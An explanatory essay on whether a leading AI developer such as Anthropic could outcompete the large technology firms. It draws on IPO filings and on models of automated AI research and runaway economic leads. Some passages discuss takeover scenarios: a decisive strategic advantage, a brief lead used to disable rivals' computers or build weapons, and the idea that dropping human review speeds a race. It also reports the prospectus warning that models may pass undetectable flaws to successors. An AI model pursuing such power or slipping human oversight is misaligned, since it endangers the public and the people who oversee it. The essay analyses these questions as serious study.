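# Could a leading AI developer outcompete the large technology firms?

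## What would it mean to outcompete the large technology firms?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable in existence at a given date. Only a handful of companies build them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent developers, meaning that building frontier models is their main business. The large technology firms are Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, all of which had large businesses before the current AI boom.

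In November 2026 Anthropic, founded only five years earlier, went public. The sale price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors were willing to consider that an independent developer might join or pass the large firms.

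Some people expect much more than that. Anthropic believes that AI will transform every sector "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet" (quoted in Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution is called transformative AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, has argued that whoever builds such a technology first might gain a permanent lead over everyone else.

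### Who competes

The independent developers and the large technology firms also face other competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) counts Elon Musk's SpaceX, which builds rockets as well as AI models, among Anthropic's rivals. In China, Moonshot develops the Kimi models and competes largely on price. Other companies mainly supply these competitors. Nvidia designs AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced ones, and cloud companies rent out computers by the hour or the year.

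Google is hard to classify because it plays every role. It builds its own frontier models, the Gemini series, and could well be the leading developer, in which case the contest would end with one large technology firm beating the other four. It also rents computers to Anthropic, sells Claude to its cloud customers and owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Amazon also supplies Anthropic, resells Claude and holds a stake of similar size. Microsoft is OpenAI's most important backer, and City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes how both independent developers reach corporate customers through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

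None of this gives the large firms control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. But it does mean that Google and Amazon share in Anthropic's success, so "outcompete" needs a more careful definition than it would if the companies had no stake in each other.

### Three grades of winning

People who say that an AI developer will beat the large technology firms may mean any of three things:

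1. The developer earns more than the large firms, in revenue or in profit.
2. The developer displaces the large firms in their own markets, such as search, cloud computing, office software and advertising.
3. The developer has a lead that no rival can close.

Anthropic could reach grade 1 without reaching grade 2. Suppose it one day earns more than Alphabet. Anthropic draws "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and has no advertising or cloud division. Its customers pay for things like help with programming, which they never bought from a search engine, so Alphabet could keep every advertiser it has. Alphabet's cloud division might even grow by renting more computers to Anthropic and reselling more Claude.

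If a developer sells an assistant so good that companies give up Microsoft's office software for it, Microsoft has lost a market, which is grade 2. But if Google or OpenAI can offer an equally good assistant within half a year, the customers can move again, and the developer is nowhere near grade 3. The market for AI models already shows this sort of turnover. The Los Angeles Times credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with helping the company surpass OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi judged that Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI by the third quarter of 2026, then put it back in front because of its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are one commentator's rankings, but Yeni Şafak also reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long.

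A developer need not reach the grades in order, either. One that answered everyone's questions for free and without advertisements could ruin the search business while earning very little. Another might have a model that rivals could not catch up with, but keep it in the laboratory and sell nothing.

Grade 1 is mostly easy to check, although the accounts leave room for argument. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic can book the whole price as revenue and treat Amazon's cut as a cost (gross reporting), or book only what remains after the cut (net reporting). City AM reports that Anthropic apparently uses the gross method for some of these sales, while OpenAI uses the net method for some of its own, so the same business would look larger in Anthropic's books. Profit leaves even more room for argument. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives both an operating profit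 of $974 million and a net loss of $66.3 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. The loss came mostly from a paper charge, because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the liability on its books rose with the company's value. The operating figure is therefore more informative for a comparison with Microsoft or Alphabet.

Market value is not on the list because it depends on what investors expect a company to earn, and those expectations can change very fast. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week in October, Saini and Wang reported. Anthropic did not gain or lose a market during that week.

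Grade 3 is the hardest to pin down, because a large lead may not be permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a modelling study by the American policy research institute RAND, offers a usable test: whether the gap between leader and follower shrinks or widens over time. If rivals can catch up by imitating and investing, even a big early lead is temporary. If the leader's advantages reinforce themselves, a modest lead can grow until the follower can no longer contest the leader's position. Knowing who is ahead today, and by how much, therefore settles very little about grade 3 without knowing which way the gap is moving and why. Grade 3 is also harder to reach than a lasting lead over a single rival, because a developer has to stay out of reach of every well-funded rival at once.

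### What a frontier model costs

Compute is the hardware, and the time on it, that a company needs to train and run AI models. In practice, this means data centres full of specialised chips and the electricity to power them.

A developer pays for compute in two ways. The first is training, in which a model processes huge amounts of text and other data and then attempts set tasks, while software adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its output. A single run can last weeks or months. Anthropic's share prospectus, as quoted by Financial Express, says a run can cost "many millions of dollars" and "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". The cost is the same whether the finished model attracts ten customers or ten million, which favours companies with many customers to spread it over or enough cash to absorb a failure.

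The second is running the finished model. Every question a customer asks occupies chips for a time, so this bill grows with use. By contrast, once a company has written a word processor, another copy costs almost nothing. An AI developer that doubles its sales needs much more compute unless it makes its models cheaper to run, and it profits from the extra sales only if its prices exceed the running cost.

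Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute to train and run models in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reports. That was nearly three-fifths of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses and about three times what it spent on compute the year before. The figure combines training and running, so it doesn't show what any particular Claude model cost to build. Anthropic expects compute and infrastructure to remain its largest operating expense for the foreseeable future, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*.

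Training is a recurring expense for a company that wants to stay at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped training would soon be selling an old product. Because the supply of chips is limited, a developer must also divide them between serving paying customers, which pushes it towards grade 1, and research to try to extend its lead.

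### How to measure a lead in months

A lead in AI is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If the leader's model scores 60 on a test in January and a rival's model first scores 60 in May, the lead in January was four months. By May the leader may have reached 75, and nobody can know yet how long the rival will take to get there. A lead can be measured only in hindsight, so any figure for the current lead is an estimate.

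The research institute Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak. An open, or open-weight, model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run; Claude and ChatGPT's models are closed. The newspaper does not explain how Epoch AI reached the number, which compares two classes of model rather than individual companies such as Anthropic and Google. It is still a useful first indication that people in the industry measure such gaps in months.

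The measured lead depends on the test, because a follower may catch up in mathematics while remaining far behind at running a long programming project. It can also depend on when companies choose to release their models. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, and a comparison of products on sale would have missed whatever that model could do. If research speeds up, a four-month lead also represents more progress than before.

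### The Anthropic prospectus

Much of what outsiders know about an independent developer's finances comes from its S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. The company files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The part meant for investors, called the prospectus, describes the company's business, accounts and risks.

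Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before filing publicly on 26 October. The public version had blanks where investors expected third-quarter results and a table of contractual obligations. An amendment on 2 November filled most of them, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

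SEC staff can question a company about its draft, but the SEC does not vouch for the result. The cover of the prospectus carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. The threat of a lawsuit is what makes the figures credible. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, better known as Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. They can sue every director and everyone who signed it. PolicyRisk's *Civil Liabilities on Account of False Registration Statement* also lists the accountants and other experts who certified parts of it, and the banks that sold the offering. A chief executive who exaggerates in an interview faces far less legal risk.

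Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, so it matters which version a figure comes from. Press reports of a leaked draft in September said Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on chips and data centres. The November amendment gave commitments of $895.4 billion. The two figures may not count quite the same things, but the later one is much closer to what the directors can be sued over.

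The same law has a less helpful effect on the "Risk Factors" section. A company may be sued if a risk it left out comes true, but it loses almost nothing by listing a far-fetched one, so lawyers list everything. The SEC tried to curb the habit in 2020 with *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, partly because companies were padding their filings with risks that could apply to any offering. Among other changes, it required a summary of at most two pages when the risk section runs past 15, according to the National Law Review. This does not seem to have worked, as *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that a review of 88 companies' annual reports in early 2021 found the sections getting even longer. Anthropic's risk section runs to more than 90 pages, according to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets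 Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026).

Some parts of the prospectus therefore deserve more trust than others. Revenue for a past quarter is about as reliable as company figures get. Run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a year, is less reliable. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one unusually busy month raises the annual figure. Anthropic's lawyers include a risk factor when they think a danger is worth naming, so its inclusion is poor evidence that the danger is likely. A risk factor is better evidence when it describes the company's actual position, as when Anthropic writes that it competes for compute with richer companies that build their own models.

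A company can also list many dangers while promoting itself to investors. After a close reading, thezvi complains that Anthropic plays down the gravest risks of AI to sound like a normal company. The commentator also takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Accountants cannot certify that claim, but it bears more directly on grade 3 than any figure in the accounts.

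## Could automated AI research turn a short lead into a large one?

A lead of a few months would normally matter little. It could matter much more once AI models do AI research, because a better model would help its developer build the next one sooner, and the next one would help even more. Rivals' models will help them too, so the leader pulls further ahead only if its feedback loop starts earlier or is stronger than theirs.

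### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. This goes well beyond grade 3, since a company could keep every rival out of reach without being able to overthrow a government. His answer depends on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the frontrunner will probably finish before the runner-up starts, even if they were only months apart. If it lasts decades, the runner-up has plenty of time to copy, buy or steal the frontrunner's technology.

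The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code could improve so fast that one small project might overtake the rest of the world. He expected most of the progress to come from a few deep insights about intelligence, which a single team could find first. Hanson thought that capable AI would need a very large number of small improvements, too many for any one project to make itself. He expected projects to trade and copy these improvements, so the whole field would advance at roughly the same pace.

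In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual because, before anyone has an AI that transforms the economy, people will already be using a slightly worse one to speed things up. He therefore expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. In that case, the leader's competitors would also have strong AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2019 post that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was gradual. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his later assessment of the post, restates the argument. After the industrial revolution began, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could plausibly have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage. No country kept its inventions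 to itself for 30 years, but a company might do so for a year or two. Kokotajlo expected the company's lead to grow during that time, because a project with more ideas finds new ones faster.

Christiano objected that a secretive project would cut itself off from the chips, money and outside inventions it needs, so projects that traded for them would overtake it. But a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine and as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their models. Secrecy therefore seems more practical for an AI developer than his objection implies.

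### How AI could speed up AI research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how the feedback would work. It begins when AI systems can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing a research question to running the experiments and training the next model. The developer can then run many copies at once. Forethought, which published a summary of the paper, expects these automated researchers to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon afterwards. The automated researchers look for better software, such as new network designs, training methods and data. Each improvement lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which find the next improvement.

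Automated AI research can improve software without new chip factories, so software could progress much faster than hardware. If the acceleration sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

Diminishing returns work against the feedback from automated AI research. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, and they can make each one, such as removing duplicated text from the training data, only once. Eth and Davidson therefore compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and found that software had probably improved faster. In their model, this means the feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and the first AI able to automate AI research could lead to dramatically more capable systems within months.

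Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the condition in mathematical form. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *R* the amount of research. The pace of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

where δ is a constant, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a 1 percent rise in *A* lets the same chips do η percent more of it. The pace of progress then rises by about λη + 1 − β percent. Progress accelerates if this exceeds the 1 percent by which *A* has grown, which happens when λη is greater than β.

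AI can do only some research tasks so far, and more copies do not make up for a skill that none of them has. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. An explosion therefore requires AI to get more research out of each chip (efficiency) and, at the same time, become able to do more kinds of task (capability). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the whole research process, while improving capability alone forces the developer to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

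Tadepalli estimates one rate of return for capability and another for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases.

The odds that automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion are close to even, mostly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulation runs where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, and in 85 percent of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

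### What happens to a three-month lead

An explosion would make the leader's models improve very fast, but it would not by itself lengthen the lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and effective compute doubles every six months. Effective compute counts better software as extra hardware, so a developer that halves the number of chips it needs for the same result has doubled its effective compute. Three months is half a doubling, which gives the leader about 1.4 times the follower's effective compute. The assumed pace, fourfold a year, is a little faster than the threefold yearly improvement in training algorithms that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work.

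The leader now reaches the level at which its AI makes research four times as fast. The follower continues at the old pace and needs three months to reach the same level. By then the leader has made 12 months of old-pace progress, or two doublings, and has four times the follower's effective compute. If the follower then speeds up by the same factor, the gap in effective compute stays at four times. But the follower needs only three months to reach the level the leader has already reached, so the lead in calendar time is still three months, as it was at the start.

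A ceiling on progress would close even the fourfold gap. Suppose that software can improve only 16-fold beyond the point at which the leader sped up, and that both companies have the same chips. Effective compute then develops as follows, with the leader's starting level as 1:

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 times |
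| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 times |
| 6 | 16 (ceiling) | 4 | 4 times |
| 9 | 16 | 16 | None |

Kokotajlo explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his 2019 argument went wrong at this point because he measured the lead in ideas and then treated it as a lead in time. He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

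The leader does worse if the speed-up reaches both companies at once, perhaps because someone publishes the method or because the leader sells the model that does the research. The follower then makes what used to be three months of progress in about three weeks. The leader still has 1.4 times the follower's effective compute, but its lead in calendar time shrinks by three quarters. Kokotajlo thinks something like this is realistic, because a leading project gets many of its ideas from public research. He concluded that his original argument supported nearly the opposite of what he had claimed, but he still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

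This also makes it hard for a leading developer to decide whether to sell its best research model. Selling it brings in revenue, which helps with grade 1, but lets rivals speed up their research too. Keeping it in the laboratory protects the lead but earns nothing directly.

Even if the lead is still three months, a fourfold gap matters if the leader can use that time to do something that has a lasting effect and that a 1.4-fold gap would not allow. Such a brief advantage is therefore more useful for seizing power than for winning markets. Disabling a rival's computers would qualify, and so might a weapon that others could not counter. Replacing Microsoft's office software probably would not, because customers have to test the new product, retrain their staff and move their files, and they do not do this four times as fast just because a laboratory does research four times as fast.

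If each improvement speeds up research, the follower still moves along the same curve three months behind, but the capability gap widens until the leader nears the ceiling. If the leader climbs the whole curve in under three months, it finishes before the follower starts, which is Bostrom's fast takeoff. The height of the ceiling therefore matters a great deal, and Davidson and Houlden make it central to their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

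Some ceilings may be quite low. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential, which can at most double in efficiency. AI may also help with only some parts of the work. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves but falls no further until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial help to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows. A follower a few months behind could catch up during the slow part.

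### Experiments need compute

Automated researchers would also have to test their ideas, which usually means training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. If thousands of automated researchers share the chips that a few hundred people used before, most of their ideas will have to wait for chips to become available.

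How serious this is depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this by studying the behaviour of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If a company responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, the available compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

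Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ widely. In the simpler model the elasticity is 2.58, so a 1 percent rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. That would make an explosion possible. But frontier models grew enormously over the decade, so a realistic test of a new idea came to need far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu count the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its raw compute, the estimate is −0.10. In theory the elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

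In that case, an explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have started the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

I would not rely much on either number. Both rest on 27 observations, one per company per year. The authors had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so. The authors do not say which model is correct.

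Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This helps only if researchers can test ideas on small models. A developer will use the more efficient algorithms in its largest model too, so a full-sized test will still take the same share of its chips. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well results from small models carry over to large ones, and whether AI can get better than people at predicting this.

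If compute limits the speed of AI research, the company with the most chips will do research fastest, even if another company has a better model. This would favour the large technology firms, since Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google and Amazon.

### Has the speed-up begun?

AI already does a lot of work inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results given its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. Citing figures from Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute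 going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a company's compute use measures its inputs rather than its results. Estimates of productivity gains are much lower. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, respondents reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's figure for one of its 2026 models, also based on self-reports, was about four times.

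In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, which found that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August, still under human supervision. These ratings deserve some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Also in September, the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

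These two findings are more compatible than they may seem. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall speed. Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, so the real gain could be larger. But The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

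Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's data sceptically in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He argues that the company's models have made no clear progress on tasks from its real research, even as they improved elsewhere. This is one person's interpretation of a single company's tests, but it fits what one would expect if models are getting better at well-defined problems faster than at research as a whole.

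Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. They took the effect of efficiency on the index from earlier studies. Under these assumptions, progress sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising.

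Feedback of that strength would still help. Nine is about 60 percent of 15, so each step of progress leads to another 0.6 of a step, then 0.36, and so on. If the effect stayed constant, the total would be about two and a half times the original step. A developer with this feedback progresses faster than one without it, but it cannot keep accelerating with only its existing people and chips.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that figure is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the feedback would already be strong enough. The same uncertainty dominates Tadepalli's simulations. Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling is evidence against the tenfold figure, but it is not conclusive, because an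 acceleration could start slowly.

Even a real acceleration in AI research might not help a company sell anything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make AI economically valuable. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI gets plenty of feedback to learn from. Checking whether a legal strategy or a marketing plan was good is much harder. A developer could therefore get far ahead in AI research and still offer lawyers a product only slightly better than its competitors' products.

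### "Closing the loop"

If thezvi reads the prospectus correctly, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop on automated AI research. This is weaker evidence for a runaway lead than it sounds, because a company can lose by failing at something that several rivals achieve, just as an airline would lose if it were the only one without jets. If OpenAI and Google close the loop at about the same time as Anthropic, all three will move faster, and none will necessarily gain on the others.

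Other parts of the prospectus describe AI-led research as a danger. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that a model could pass its flaws on to its successors, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate". A leading developer could lose its advantage because of these problems. If Anthropic has to stop and check each model before letting it build the next, its rivals get time to catch up.

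According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic discloses in an amended version of the prospectus that it has already used AI to develop models whose jumps in capability its staff did not recognise until development was complete. It also says its internal assessments suggest that a sharp acceleration could come very soon, although it has not classified any existing model as having crossed that threshold.

Anthropic promises to keep people involved in development even if it becomes able to automate the work completely, and it is considering adding this promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal safety rules. Keeping the promise could put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a race, because people will probably be the slowest part of the process by then. A rival that removed them might improve faster even if it started with a weaker model.

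## Do economic models show an early lead becoming permanent?

A developer can extend its lead through sales as well as through automated research. It spends revenue from customers on chips, uses the chips to serve more customers, and learns from how they use the model. Economists can model this loop with equations and check whether it widens the gap between the developer and its rivals or lets the gap close, which is the test for grade 3.

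Two models show an early lead becoming permanent. Tobias Sytsma built the more detailed one for RAND, which published it in February 2026. Tom Davidson proposed a simpler one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Both mainly compare countries or groups of countries, so their results need some adapting before they apply to companies such as Anthropic or Google.

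### RAND's three gaps

Sytsma's model has a leader and a follower. Each produces a single good using capital, human workers and AI, and the AI can do any job that a person can. The leader may be ahead in technology (*T*, how productive its AI and workers are), in deployment (*D*, how much work its AI does) and in hardware (*H*, the chips, data centres and power available to run the AI).

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

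d*T*/d*t* = φ + *aT* + β*D*

d*D*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*T* + *bD* − τ · max(*D* − *H*, 0)

d*H*/d*t* = ψ + μ*Y* + *cH*

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ and ψ) is the head start, which fades after a few months or years.

The terms with *a*, *b* and *c* describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. If *a* is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 the technology gap halves in about five years. If *a* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI further, so the gap grows faster as it widens. In the simulations, *b* and *c* are always negative, while *a* can be positive or negative.

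The remaining terms link the gaps to each other:

- β is learning from use. Only AI that the leader has the hardware to run counts here, so when hardware is short, *H* replaces *D*.
- ρ is the extra deployment that better technology brings, because more people want to use it.
- τ is a brake that applies when deployment runs ahead of hardware.
- μ is the extra hardware that the leader builds with its extra income, where *Y* is the income gap.

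Once the head start has faded, these numbers decide whether the gaps grow. If hardware is plentiful, they grow whenever *a* is positive. They also grow if *a* is negative but

βρ > *ab*

The left side is the strength of the loop from better technology to wider use and back to better technology. The right side is the strength of catch-up. If hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more AI only by building more hardware, so the loop runs through investment instead. When capital adjusts quickly, the gaps then grow if

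βμ > *a*(*c* + μ)

Neither condition depends on the size of the initial lead. A bigger lead makes the income gap reach a given size sooner, but it can't make a narrowing gap widen.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. He tried head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and two speeds of investment: fast capital, where investment follows productivity at once, and slow capital, where it builds up gradually out of savings. During the head start, the leader pulls further ahead of the follower at a random rate. At the highest rate, a 24-month head start leaves the leader about seven times ahead.

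| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow capital) | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

The gap closes in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start is. A longer head start makes the hundredfold gap more common, and slow capital makes it less common, mainly because both affect how far the leader gets within 20 years.

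If two economies start out equal, one has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other for 20 years to become a hundred times larger. The exact threshold matters little, since lowering it from a hundredfold to fiftyfold raises the share of model runs that reach it by only about one percentage point.

In the remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the row, the gap widens slowly. After 20 years the leader's income averages only 1.3 times the follower's. RAND counts these runs as a decisive economic advantage because the gap is still growing, but a follower could catch up with a leader that earns only 30 percent more.

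Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive *a*, meaning self-reinforcing technology. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 reached it more slowly by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it purely through the loop between technology and use, because a leader whose deployment grows quickly soon runs short of hardware.

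### One assumption produces most of the result

Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up about 62 percent of that range, so about that share of runs started from the assumption that technology is self-reinforcing. With the other ranges he chose, a positive *a* always makes the gap widen, so every run in which the gap closed came from the other 38 percent.

Dividing his results by the expected number of runs of each kind gives a rather different picture from the headline shares:

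| Outcome by year 20 | Self-reinforcing technology (about 2,500 runs) | No self-reinforcement (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | None | 56% |
| Gap widens but stays below hundredfold | 22% | 38% |
| Gap reaches hundredfold | 78% | 5% |

The headline shares therefore result mostly from the range for *a*. If there is a 10 percent chance that technology is self-reinforcing in this sense, and the rest of the model is right, the probability of a hundredfold gap is about 13 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the probability rises to about 42 percent. RAND warns in its summary that the results are not calibrated forecasts.

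Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on Eth and Davidson's figure that better software doubles effective compute about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. The extra growth is then 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53 a year.

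This calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower does the same three months later, as in the example where effective compute grows at four times the old pace, the capability gap stops growing then. Sytsma's model instead holds *a* constant for all 20 years. Taken literally, the model would turn a twofold technology lead with *a* at 0.50 into a ratio with more than 6,600 digits, even if the other terms contributed nothing.

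Sytsma knows that his straight-line equations can't hold at such sizes, and he notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would end up very large but finite. His *a* also combines the leader's self-improvement with the follower's copying, which could change separately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the two separately, with a follower that is six months behind. In that model, copying closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, and the follower's own research also speeds up as its AI improves.

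The runs without self-reinforcement depend on guesses too. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow the ranges. With every parameter at the middle of its range (*a* = −0.15), the gap widens as long as hardware is plentiful, because the loop between technology and use (βρ = 0.25) is about seven times as strong as catch-up (*ab* = 0.034). Once hardware runs short, the loop through investment (0.026) is slightly weaker than catch-up (0.028), and the gap closes. It would widen instead if the leader spent a little more of its income on hardware or learned a little more from its customers.

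The loop could therefore work without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma built one case to show this, in which all three gaps would shrink by about a fifth each year if left alone. Very strong links between technology and use, together with heavy spending on hardware, still produced an income gap comparable to the one in his intelligence-explosion case. This is good evidence that such a runaway lead is possible, but little evidence of how likely one is.

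### From countries to companies

The leader in RAND's model starts level with its rivals or ahead of them in technology, deployment and hardware. An independent developer with the best AI model may be ahead in technology while Google and Amazon have far more hardware and income. The income gap is then negative for the developer, and the μ term favors its rivals. The shortage of hardware also limits how many customers the developer can serve and learn from.

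The "leader" in Sytsma's sense could then be Google even if Claude is the better model, which favors the large technology firms. According to RAND's summary, a country may likewise not need the best model if it wins the races to deploy AI and build infrastructure.

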